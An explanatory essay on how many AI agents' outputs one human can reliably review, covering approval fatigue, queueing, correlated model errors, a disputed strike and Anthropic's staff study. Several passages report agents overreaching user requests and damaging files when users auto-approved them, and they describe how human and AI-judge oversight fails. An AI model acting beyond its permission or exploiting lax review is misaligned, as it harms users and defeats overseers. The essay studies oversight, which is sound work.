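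- Semafor's sources blamed people and not AI, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says that a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing targets.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

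Most of these accounts could be true at once. If Maven displayed an old record correctly, the record was wrong before any AI used it, and Palantir may be right that its software worked as designed. Outdated maps contributed to NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, before Maven existed. But staff may also have relied on Maven too much, for instance by assuming someone had recently checked any target it displayed.

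Whichever account is right, the approvers probably lacked independent evidence. Semafor notes that nothing in their files would have made them suspect a mistake unless they compared new satellite photos with older ones. They might have had the training, time and power to refuse, and still have approved the strike. The tracing condition may also have failed, because the analyst who knew that the site had changed apparently had no part in approving the attack, and those who approved it may not have known how old their information was. A person may well have made the final decision, as the military says, without knowing that the site had changed.

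TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that Palantir has begun to emphasise civilian protection when promoting its technology. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) argues there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

Since the strike, US Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. This could give approvers the independent evidence they lacked if the checks draw on recent satellite images or public sources such as the school's website. A second program that read the same outdated database would probably repeat the error.

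## How many decisions one person can review

An approver with good evidence and the power to refuse can still run out of time or attention. When the arts fund asks how many drafts its officer can review, it may mean how many the officer can finish in a day, how many the officer can read and still notice the serious faults, or how many decisions the officer could explain months later to an applicant or an auditor. The fund can easily count finished drafts, but that count doesn't measure what the officer noticed or could explain.

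### Getting through the drafts

The grants officer has 360 minutes a day for review, and a careful review takes 12 minutes, so the officer can do 360 ÷ 12 = 30 careful reviews a day. At four minutes each, the officer could do 90 quick ones. On the assumed figures, the officer would let through an average of 0.3 serious faults a day with 30 careful reviews and 2.7 with 90 quick ones.

Thirty drafts a day is an optimistic estimate because it leaves out the time the officer needs to switch between cases. The officer has to set aside the last applicant's accounts and work out what matters in the museum's. If that takes two minutes, each draft takes 14 minutes and the officer can review 25 a day. The two minutes are invented, and the real time probably varies a lot with how similar the cases are and how often someone interrupts. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes 14 developers who regularly run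 several coding agents at once. They already found it a burden to keep track of the agents and to recover their place after interruptions.

Nobody can review for every minute of the day, either. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. The officer's 360 minutes of review already take up 75% of an eight-hour day, not counting email and other work. The operators in those studies had to react to events as they happened, so the threshold may be different for desk work.

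### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers have studied a similar problem, which is how many robots one person can run at once. They call this number the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again. The usual formula is

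fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot can search a building for 20 minutes on its own and then needs five minutes of instructions. While it searches, the operator can instruct four other robots, so the fan-out is 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, illustrate the extremes of how much attention a machine needs with a car, which needs steering almost all the time, and a factory robot that runs for months after a day of setup. In their tests on simulated search tasks, users left robots alone for less time than they could have. Users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and gave it short tasks because they didn't trust it with long ones. Olsen and Wood also expect interaction time to grow with the number of robots, because the operator has to decide which one needs help and recall what it was doing.

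Cummings and Mitchell add the time a robot spends waiting for help, either because the operator is busy with another robot or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. Their version is

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot in the example waits five minutes, the fan-out falls from five to 20 ÷ 10 + 1 = 3.

In an experiment on how much waiting matters, 12 people, most with military or flying experience, supervised four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions. Unnoticed problems caused most of the delay, an average of 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues. Including the delays lowered the estimated fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The estimate fell by 36% even when the software armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another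 version warned operators of upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule, but its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so these percentages are rough.

An agent that produces 20 drafts in 360 minutes takes 18 minutes per draft. If it waited for the grants officer's answer before starting another, the formula would give a fan-out of 18 ÷ 12 + 1 = 2.5 agents. Each agent would finish a draft every 30 minutes, or 12 a day, so 2.5 agents would produce 30. But the fund's agents start the next application without waiting, so each produces 20 drafts a day and 1.5 agents fill the officer's time. The officer reviews 30 drafts a day in either case, so the number of drafts is a more useful measure of capacity than the number of agents.

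The correction for waiting also works badly for drafts. A drone that needs help may fly into danger while it waits, but a draft does not get worse overnight. The applicant waits longer, but the officer still completes 30 reviews a day. The correction fits better when an agent stops mid-task to ask permission, because its work then stalls.

A more serious problem is that the formula treats an interaction as finished once the robot is performing acceptably again. The operator can often see whether it is, because a robot that needs help has stopped or gone off course. But a draft that counts a donation twice looks the same as a correct one. If the officer misses the error and finishes the review on time, the formula still counts the review as a success.

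### Why people miss rare faults

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in regular steps and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the double jumps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

In such experiments, a person who looks away for a moment misses the signal and cannot go back to it. Airport screeners and radiologists have a different task, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, because the image stays in front of them until they choose to move on. A draft stays on the officer's screen too, so research on screening is probably a better guide than these experiments.

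In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people search for targets in pictures somewhat like airport X-rays. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and his colleagues suggested that people give up each search sooner after a long run of pictures without a target.

Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many searchers who missed a rare target had seen it but pressed the wrong key out of habit. They asked 20 young adults to look for tools among other objects and let half of them correct their previous answer. When 2% of the pictures contained a tool, the group that could correct answers missed 10% of the tools, and the other group missed 31%. A chance to correct mistakes might also help approvers who click quickly. If the fund held each letter for ten minutes before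 sending it, the officer could take back an approval they regretted.

Careful reviewers may need a different remedy. The people in this experiment took less than three seconds per picture, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study that found no effect of rarity on accuracy. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites other studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners missed more targets when targets were rare.

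Boredom may be a large part of why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed results from 60 people who looked for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare.

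Reviewers are more likely to miss a fault when its particular kind is rare, as well as when faults in general are rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched bags for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The arts fund's 5% fault rate covers many kinds of mistake, and one kind, such as a donation counted twice, might appear in only one in a thousand drafts.

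### What happens as agents improve

These experiments used pictures, and reading a grant file is a different task. If the same tendency applies to grant files, though, an approver will catch a smaller share of an agent's errors as the agent makes fewer. Suppose a better agent reduces the arts fund's fault rate from 5% to 1%, and the officer's catch rate in careful review falls from 80% to 50% (the 50% is an invented figure).

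| In 1,000 drafts | Current agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Serious faults | 50 | 10 |
| Faults the officer catches | 40 | 5 |
| Faults that get through | 10 | 5 |
| Hours of review per fault caught | 5 | 40 |

The better agent is still an improvement, but although it makes 80% fewer faults, the number that reach applicants falls by only half. The officer spends 200 hours reviewing the thousand drafts in both cases, and with the better agent may work for a week without finding a fault. Even a very conscientious person would find it hard to stay alert in that job.

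Telling people to slow down may not help. Becker and colleagues list several remedies that failed to remove the effect, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed searchers where they hadn't looked. Planting targets worked better in their own experiments. When they mixed 50 displays known to contain a target into 250 ordinary ones, and showed people the target after each answer, people found more of the real targets. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared among the planted ones. By analogy, planting double-counted donations in the officer's queue might help the officer notice real ones, but not forged letters of support.

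A second reviewer might not help much either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a study of people labelling images of blood cells, warns that reviewers who all see few positive cases may make the same mistakes. Combining their answers then cancels fewer errors than if they erred independently. Becker and colleagues report mixed results from experiments in which two people did the search.

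### The parole judges

People often cite a 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso as evidence that reviewers tire. It covered more than 1,000 decisions made by eight experienced judges over 50 days, according to Columbia Business School's *how extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking* (2011). Prisoners won about 65% of cases at the start of a session and almost none at the end. After a food break, the rate returned to about 65%. This looked like decision fatigue, the idea that making decisions wears people out and makes their later decisions worse.

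Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard found another explanation for some of the pattern, as Collins describes in *The “effect is too large” heuristic*. They obtained data on 227 more decisions, interviewed lawyers, prison staff and a parole panel member, and learned that the order of cases was not random. The board tried to finish one prison's cases before each break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners won 15% of their cases, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer.

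Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used simulations to show that the original study overestimated the effect. Favourable rulings take longer than refusals, so judges who avoid starting a long case just before a break will mostly issue refusals at the end of a session, even if they are as alert as they were at the start.

Other evidence on decision fatigue is mixed. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* summarises research in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as a shift went on, perhaps because writing a prescription is easier than explaining why a patient doesn't need one. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) did not find the effect in medical judgements at a national telephone advice service (*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*). They note that most earlier studies looked for patterns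 in old records without registering a prediction in advance.

The parole study is therefore a poor basis for deciding how many drafts an officer should get. Even if its finding were right, it would be hard to apply here, because tired judges supposedly default to refusing parole, whereas the easy answer for someone reviewing an agent's drafts is usually to approve.

### Do people tire of approving?

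Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as a person handles more approval requests. Some of the best field evidence comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 people as they reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. The data cover 11,429 reviews in public software projects between January and July 2025.

| | Each reviewer's earliest reviews | Each reviewer's latest reviews |
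|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The agents may have improved, in which case the reviewers were right to approve more. Yu and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no direct measure of code quality. But they found that approval rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the date, and that the typical size of a change stayed about the same. In the same projects, the approval rate for changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

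Yu and colleagues think reviewers were becoming less careful, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to comment on, so that pattern would also appear if the code had improved. The median response time also rose from about four hours to more than 13, but that may just mean reviewers had a backlog.

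*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same reviewers, is less alarming. It measured how varied, specific and actionable their comments were, and found no steady decline. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but those comments seemed as informative as before. Approval also rose gradually, and at no point did reviewers suddenly stop paying attention. A manager who waited for comments to become vague would probably not notice the change.

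An experiment can show whether an approval was a mistake, because the researcher knows which requests should be refused. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve or refuse each action individually approved about 40% of those seven.

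To reduce the number of requests, Yan let another group set a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". The group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent requested approval. They saw about 11 requests instead of 18, yet let through about 60% of the actions that went too far. They had approved nearly all of these when asked.

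People probably had trouble telling which actions went too far, or assumed that the rules they had set were protecting them. The experiment can't show which, because the groups' tools differed in several ways. Fatigue seems a less likely explanation, since the group with fewer requests did no better and eighteen requests is not many. The results suggest that cutting the number of requests will not by itself make people refuse the ones they should.

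Outside experiments, some people stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports about agents and users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode". Some users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 reports, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a script may show the script's name but not what it will do. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

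*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as a sign of trust, since people may approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A company that uses past approvals to decide what an agent may do without asking could therefore mistake a tired user's clicks for permission.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, asks what would follow if reviewers do tire. In this model, a program called a guard gives each action that a coding agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. The guard lets low-scoring actions proceed and escalates the rest, which means sending them to a person. The person's reliability *r* is the chance that they stop a dangerous action, and it depends on how many actions they have reviewed so far, written ℓ:

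*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

*C* is the reviewer's capacity. Up to *C* reviews, the person catches every dangerous action. Each further review lowers the chance by two percentage points, until it reaches 20% and stays there. With a capacity of 25, the figures are:

| Reviews so far | Reviews past capacity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 45 | 20 | 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6 |
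| 65 | 40 | 1 − 0.02 × 40 = 0.2 |

A guard that escalates too few actions lets dangerous ones through, but escalating too many tires the reviewer, who then approves dangerous actions they would have stopped earlier. Turan ran the model on 125 actions. When the guard escalated all of them to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When it escalated 64% of them, the best rate, 42% of the dangerous actions got through.

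This is a simulation, and Turan assumed the fatigue curve without fitting it to real reviewers. If reviewers tire steeply enough, showing them less is bound to be safer, but the simulation can't show whether real people tire this way. Turan also chose the 125 actions to be hard, and about two-thirds of them count as dangerous. An approver whose agent is usually right faces almost the opposite situation, where the danger is that faults are too rare to keep them alert.

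The studies of real people don't show how accuracy changes with the number of decisions a person reviews in a day. The code reviewers became more approving over months, which is little evidence of what happens within a day. In only 18 requests, Yan's participants let through 40% of the actions that went too far, while Turan's reviewer would still make no mistakes at that number. A reviewer's capacity must also depend on the work, since 25 careful reviews of grant applications would take the officer five hours, while reviewing 25 requests to run a command might take a few minutes.

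The fund could plant errors in the drafts, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, and compare the share the officer catches early and late in the day. It would have to remove the errors before sending any letters. It would also need many of them, because with one planted draft a day it would take months to tell an 80% catch rate from a 60% one.

### Explaining the decision afterwards

An approver who notices every fault may still struggle to explain the decisions later. Researchers do not seem to have measured how many approved decisions a person can later explain, or how quickly that number falls as the workload rises. The closest evidence is on how well people understand an agent's work when they accept it.

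In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people described how they check AI systems' work. When short of time, they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the system had produced its output. Many judged only the visible result. Some had kept up a conversation with the AI without really thinking about its content, and did not always notice this at the time. An officer who works this way may approve a sound grant without being able to say why the museum qualified.

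Asking approvers how well they understood a case is a poor test of how well they reviewed it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new way of displaying an agent's steps. People found errors faster and felt more confident with it, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate. A manager who looked only at speed and confidence would have thought the new display let each person review more decisions.

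To test this directly, someone could pick 20 approved grants at random a month after the decisions and ask the officer why each applicant qualified, what counted against them and what would have changed the decision. An independent reader could then compare the answers with the files. Repeating the test for decisions made in busy and quiet weeks would show how much workload matters.

The officer would need notes to do well on it. At 25 decisions a day, an officer approves or refuses about 3,000 applications in six months, which is too many to remember. If the officer spends three minutes on each case writing down the main reason and the strongest doubt, each draft takes 17 minutes, including the time to switch between cases, and the officer can review 21 a day instead of 25. The agent could write the note instead, but the officer could then tell an auditor only the reasons the agent gave.

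Some decisions need much less explanation than others. If a hundred applications arrived after the deadline, the officer can explain all hundred refusals in one sentence after checking only the dates. If the fund has to choose between digitising newspapers and repairing a theatre roof, the officer needs reasons for that choice. A daily target that counts every draft equally will leave too little time for the harder cases.

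## Whether more agents mean more decisions or a longer queue

The arts fund can add an agent in an afternoon, but it would need months to hire and train a second grants officer. If the new agent drafts decisions on other applications, the officer has more decisions to approve, and extra drafters can create more work than the officer can handle. The fund could instead use the agent as an adviser that examines an application for which another agent has already drafted a decision. This gives the officer a second opinion, though the adviser may repeat the first agent's mistakes.

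### More drafters

A draft has no effect until the officer has dealt with it, so the number of decisions in a day is the smaller of two figures:

decisions = min(drafts produced, drafts reviewed)

The bottleneck is the step that limits the output of the whole process. The management writer Eliyahu Goldratt based his Theory of Constraints on the principle that speeding up any other step does not raise output. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) applies the theory to AI-written code that waits for human approval.

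One agent gives the officer 20 drafts a day, which take four hours to review carefully and leave two hours spare. A second agent fills those two hours. After that, the fund can let drafts pile up or tell the officer to hurry.

| Agents | Drafts a day | Minutes per review | Reviews a day | Serious faults let through a day | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 12 | 20 | 0.2 | None |
| Two | 40 | 12 | 30 | 0.3 | Grows by 10 a day |
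| Five, careful review | 100 | 12 | 30 | 0.3 | Grows by 70 a day |
| Five, rushed review | 100 | 3.6 | 100 | 3 | None |

With two agents, 200 drafts are waiting after 20 working days, and a new one waits almost seven working days. After a year of 250 working days, the backlog is 2,500 drafts and the wait is about four months. After that wait, the museum's accounts may be out of date, and someone has to redo the work.

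The officer can clear the backlog by rushing, but 3.6 minutes per draft allows only a quick review, and at that speed the officer misses three serious faults in every hundred drafts. With one agent, the officer missed 0.2 serious faults a day. The officer now misses three a day, which is fifteen times as many, while the fund's output has grown fivefold.

Rushing could still be worthwhile. The fund makes about 77 more sound decisions a day than it would with one agent and careful review, but also 2.8 more bad ones. If each bad decision does $18,000 of harm, the benefit outweighs the harm only when each extra sound decision is worth more than about $650. A fund paying emergency grants after a flood might accept that trade-off, because people need the money quickly. A fund that digitises old newspapers probably has less reason to. Its director may still feel pressure to rush, because the backlog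 is visible every morning and the bad payments may not be discovered until an audit.

To review all 100 drafts carefully, the fund would need 1,200 minutes a day, or three and a third officers. Three of the five agents are of little use to it unless it adds officers or lets some drafts go out unreviewed.

The table also assumes that enough people apply. If only 20 applications arrive each day, a second agent has nothing to draft. Software is different, because agents can propose changes that nobody had planned to make.

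The first few agents often add much more than later ones. Suppose the officer needs 24 minutes to handle an application without AI, and so decides 15 a day. One agent raises that to 20 and two raise it to 30, because the officer stops drafting and spends the time on review. A third adds nothing, because the officer has no time to review more drafts. An organisation that doubled its output with its first few agents may therefore be wrong to expect the same from the next few.

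### Delay before the officer is full

An officer who can review 30 drafts a day can still fall behind when an average of 29 arrive, because drafts arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. Time the officer spends without drafts to review in the morning can't be saved for a busy afternoon.

A standard queueing model assumes that drafts arrive at random and that review times vary widely around their 12-minute average. It gives a simple result, in working days of 360 minutes:

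average time from draft to decision = 1 ÷ (30 − drafts arriving per day)

| Drafts arriving a day | Officer's time in use | Average time to a decision | Average number of drafts on the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 36 minutes | 2 |
| 27 | 90% | 2 hours | 9 |
| 29 | 97% | 6 hours | 29 |

Going from 27 drafts to 29 raises output by 7% and triples the delay. At 30 the queue has no stable length and tends to keep growing. If drafts came exactly 12 minutes apart and each took exactly 12 minutes, nobody would wait, so the delay comes entirely from variation in when drafts arrive and how long they take. A real office probably falls somewhere between these extremes, but a director who wants the officer busy every minute is still accepting long waits for applicants.

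AI can make task times more uneven. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team that handles randomly arriving tasks either by hand or with AI. Using AI cuts the average time a person spends on a task, but errors missed in review come back later as rework, so most tasks go quickly and a few take very long. In the model, this unevenness can lengthen the average wait even though the average task takes less time.

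An invented version of the arts fund shows how. The average wait before the officer starts on a case is

wait = *a* × *q* ÷ (2 × (1 − *u*))

where *a* is the number of cases arriving per minute, *q* is the average of the squared handling times, and *u* is the share of the day the officer is busy. Squaring gives a few very long cases a lot of weight.

Suppose 12 cases arrive in a day, or one every 30 minutes. Without AI, each takes exactly 24 minutes, so *q* is 24² = 576, *u* is 0.8 and the average wait is 48 minutes. With an agent, review takes 12 minutes, but one case in twenty takes another three hours to correct. The average handling time falls to 21 minutes and *u* falls to 0.7. But *q* rises to 0.95 × 12² + 0.05 × 192² = 1,980, so applicants' average wait more than doubles to 110 minutes, even though the officer has less work.

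*Queue & AI* also gives a test for an overloaded office. AI can relieve it only if review and expected rework together take less time than doing the task by hand, however fast the agent writes. The arts fund passes, with 21 minutes against 24 by hand, but it would fail if one case in ten needed the extra three hours.

A long queue also discourages careful review, because each extra minute the officer spends on the museum's accounts delays every applicant behind it. The officer therefore has the strongest reason to skim when the agents have produced the most drafts.

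### More advisers on the same decision

The fund could have several agents work on the museum's application and combine their answers, instead of using them to draft more decisions. Suppose each agent estimates the museum's yearly income. If their errors are unrelated, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and averaging will cancel much of the error. But averaging won't remove an error that all the agents make, such as counting the same donation twice.

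Statisticians measure this with the variance, which is the square of the typical error (the standard deviation). Let each of *K* estimates have variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two agents, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The variance of the sum contains *K* terms of σ², one for each agent, and *K*(*K* − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *K*² gives the variance of the average:

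variance = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *K*)

Adding agents shrinks only the second part, and ρσ² remains however many the fund adds.

| Agents | Typical error if errors are unrelated | Typical error if the correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 2 | $1,414 | $1,732 |
| 5 | $894 | $1,549 |
| 20 | $447 | $1,449 |
| No limit | $0 | $1,414 |

At a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited supply of agents does no better than two agents with unrelated errors.

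Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 of them. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models shared many even when they came from different companies. The 60% figure is not a correlation, so it can't be used directly in the formula.

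In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies. If the trend has continued, a more capable adviser may also be more likely to make the same mistakes as the drafter.

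Shared errors matter even more when the officer takes agreement between agents as proof. Suppose two agents each misjudge one application in 20. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong about the same application once in 400. If the second agent repeats half of the first one's errors, both are wrong once in 40. The officer sees only that the agents agree and cannot tell from the screen whether their errors are related.

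Disagreement is more useful because it shows the officer what to check, as when one agent puts the museum's income at $90,000 and another at $70,000. The fund can make useful disagreements more likely by giving the agents different evidence, for example the accounts to one and the bank statements to the other.

In software, few organisations seem to mix their agents even this much. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) collected 248,641 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting acceptance into a project) that an AI had also reviewed. About 45,000 of these, only about 1.6% of the agent-written pull requests in the underlying data, had an author and a reviewer from different AI products. The first AI review usually arrived within minutes, so the check adds almost no delay. The study did not measure how often author and reviewer missed the same fault.

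### When a second agent adds capacity

A second agent lets the officer decide more only if it saves more of the officer's time than it takes up. It might save time by placing every figure in the draft beside the page of accounts it came from. If that cut a careful review from 12 minutes to eight, the officer could do 45 a day. This works only if the officer still catches 80% of the faults. The dermatology experiment described earlier gives some reason for doubt, since doctors often gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one.

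A second agent might also correct faults before the officer sees them. In the queueing example, each case took an average of 21 minutes, nine of them spent on corrections, so the officer could handle about 17 a day. An agent that fixed half of the faulty cases first would bring the average down to 16.5 minutes and raise capacity to almost 22. But the officer also has to read that agent's comments, and if this takes more than four and a half minutes per case, the whole gain disappears.

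Something like this seems to have happened on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) compared maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, who had adopted GitHub's AI reviewer with those who had not yet. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests. People also opened many more pull requests in the first month, and the average change added 3.8% more code. Contributors may have submitted more because they expected quick feedback. A calculation that assumes a fixed number of drafts would not predict this increase.

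*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that in other projects, reviews involving several agents were associated with shorter delays. This held both for projects that adopted AI gradually and for those that adopted agents rapidly. The finding is a correlation, and a shorter delay can also mean a less thorough review.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

The fullest account of an organisation adding more and more agents comes from Anthropic, which sells them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combined personnel records with logs of agent use, calendars, surveys and 17 interviews. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed ran for six hours for every hour employees worked. In research departments the ratio was 19 to one, according to Dominguez's *The Agent Workforce Kit* (2026). The kit also lists how output per person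 changed from December 2025.

| Output per person | Multiple of December 2025 level |
|---|---|
| Code commits per engineer | 5.1 |
| Queries per data scientist | 3.1 |
| Contracts per legal employee | 3.1 |
| Deals per salesperson | 1.7 |
| Hires per recruiter | 1.4 |

A commit is a saved set of changes to code. Output rose least for deals and hires, where a customer or candidate also has to decide. Contracts need a second party too, but contract output still tripled.

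Anthropic was growing fast over these months, and a company with a popular product will close more deals whatever tools its staff use. To separate the effect of the tools from that of growth, the researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, they counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. They compared each engineer's output with their own output in other months, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Output rose markedly after adoption.

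More code could mean more bad code. To check this, the researchers compared agent-written code with code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. They measured how much of each kind people deleted within 90 days, how much they deleted while fixing bugs, and how often they reversed a change outright. Engineers removed or reversed agent-written code at about the same rate as handwritten code.

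An equal error rate still means more errors in total when output grows. An engineer who commits five times as much code and has to reverse the same share must find and reverse five times as much. Likewise, if the arts fund's fault rate stays at 5% while its drafts multiply, so do its faulty drafts. The reversal rate also includes only faults that somebody found. Code that nobody examines closely for 90 days passes this test.

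### An army of Claudes

Although output rose, Wilmers and colleagues concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. The title comes from an employee's description of the job.

*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports, by department, how long each employee would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week at 250 words a minute.

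| Department | Hours of reading per person per week | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

The agents produce more than six million words per engineer each week, which is more than anyone could read in 168 hours. Much of this is presumably code and intermediate steps that nobody needs to read, just as the grants officer does not need every version of a letter. But the engineers must still decide what to leave unread, often with little information. One engineer complained that agents ask for trivial help as urgently as they would in an emergency, so people can infer little about what matters from the order of the queue.

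Employees responded by building tools to manage the agents, such as monitors, written instructions and agents that check other agents. This "meta-work" rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. An automatic classifier produced these figures from one-line summaries, and they don't measure working hours. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company had grown.

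Even if attention is the bottleneck, output per person could rise fivefold for two reasons. Engineers who used to spend most of the day writing code may now spend that time checking it, like the officer who stops drafting and spends the whole day on review. They may also check each change less closely than before. The published figures don't separate these explanations because they cover the number of commits and contracts, not the time spent on each.

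### How far the Anthropic figures reach

The six-to-one ratio depends heavily on how hours are counted, and six agent hours don't equal the work of six people. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) explains that the researchers counted 40 hours a week for each employee and left waits of more than 30 minutes out of the agents' hours, so shorter waits may count as agent work. When one agent starts several others, their hours also add up, so ten of them running for an hour count as ten hours.

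OpenAI has published a comparable figure for its research teams of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday by mid-August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. That is far below the 19 to one in Anthropic's research departments, though some of the gap may come from differences in how the two companies count.

The 80% waiting share is also hard to interpret. It may include nights, weekends and meetings, when a session stays open and nobody intends to answer. Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. Paying an idle grants officer wastes money, but an agent that waits overnight may cost almost nothing. The figure does show that the agents rarely held up the work.

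Wilmers and colleagues warn that "tool adoption is not random" and that more code does not necessarily mean better code. Comparing engineers with themselves removes lasting differences between people, such as skill, but it doesn't account for an engineer adopting agents in the same month they start a project that needs a lot of new code. The study also covers only one company, which makes the agents and has staff who know them unusually well. Outside researchers questioned the motives behind the report and its framing because it appeared shortly before an expected share listing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage.

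Elsewhere, people seem to run far fewer agents at once. *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* analysed 30 days of Claude Code use and found that 84% of users never ran more than two agents at once, while under 5% ever ran four or more. Even those heavier users spent over 80% of their active time on a single agent. The data comes from Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, and doesn't count the helpers an agent starts within a session. Limited attention would explain the pattern, but so would inexperience or a shortage of work that people can do in parallel.

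### What happened to code review queues

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had told its developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests came in faster than people could review them and took longer to finish. The queue for substantial reviews never regained its earlier speed.

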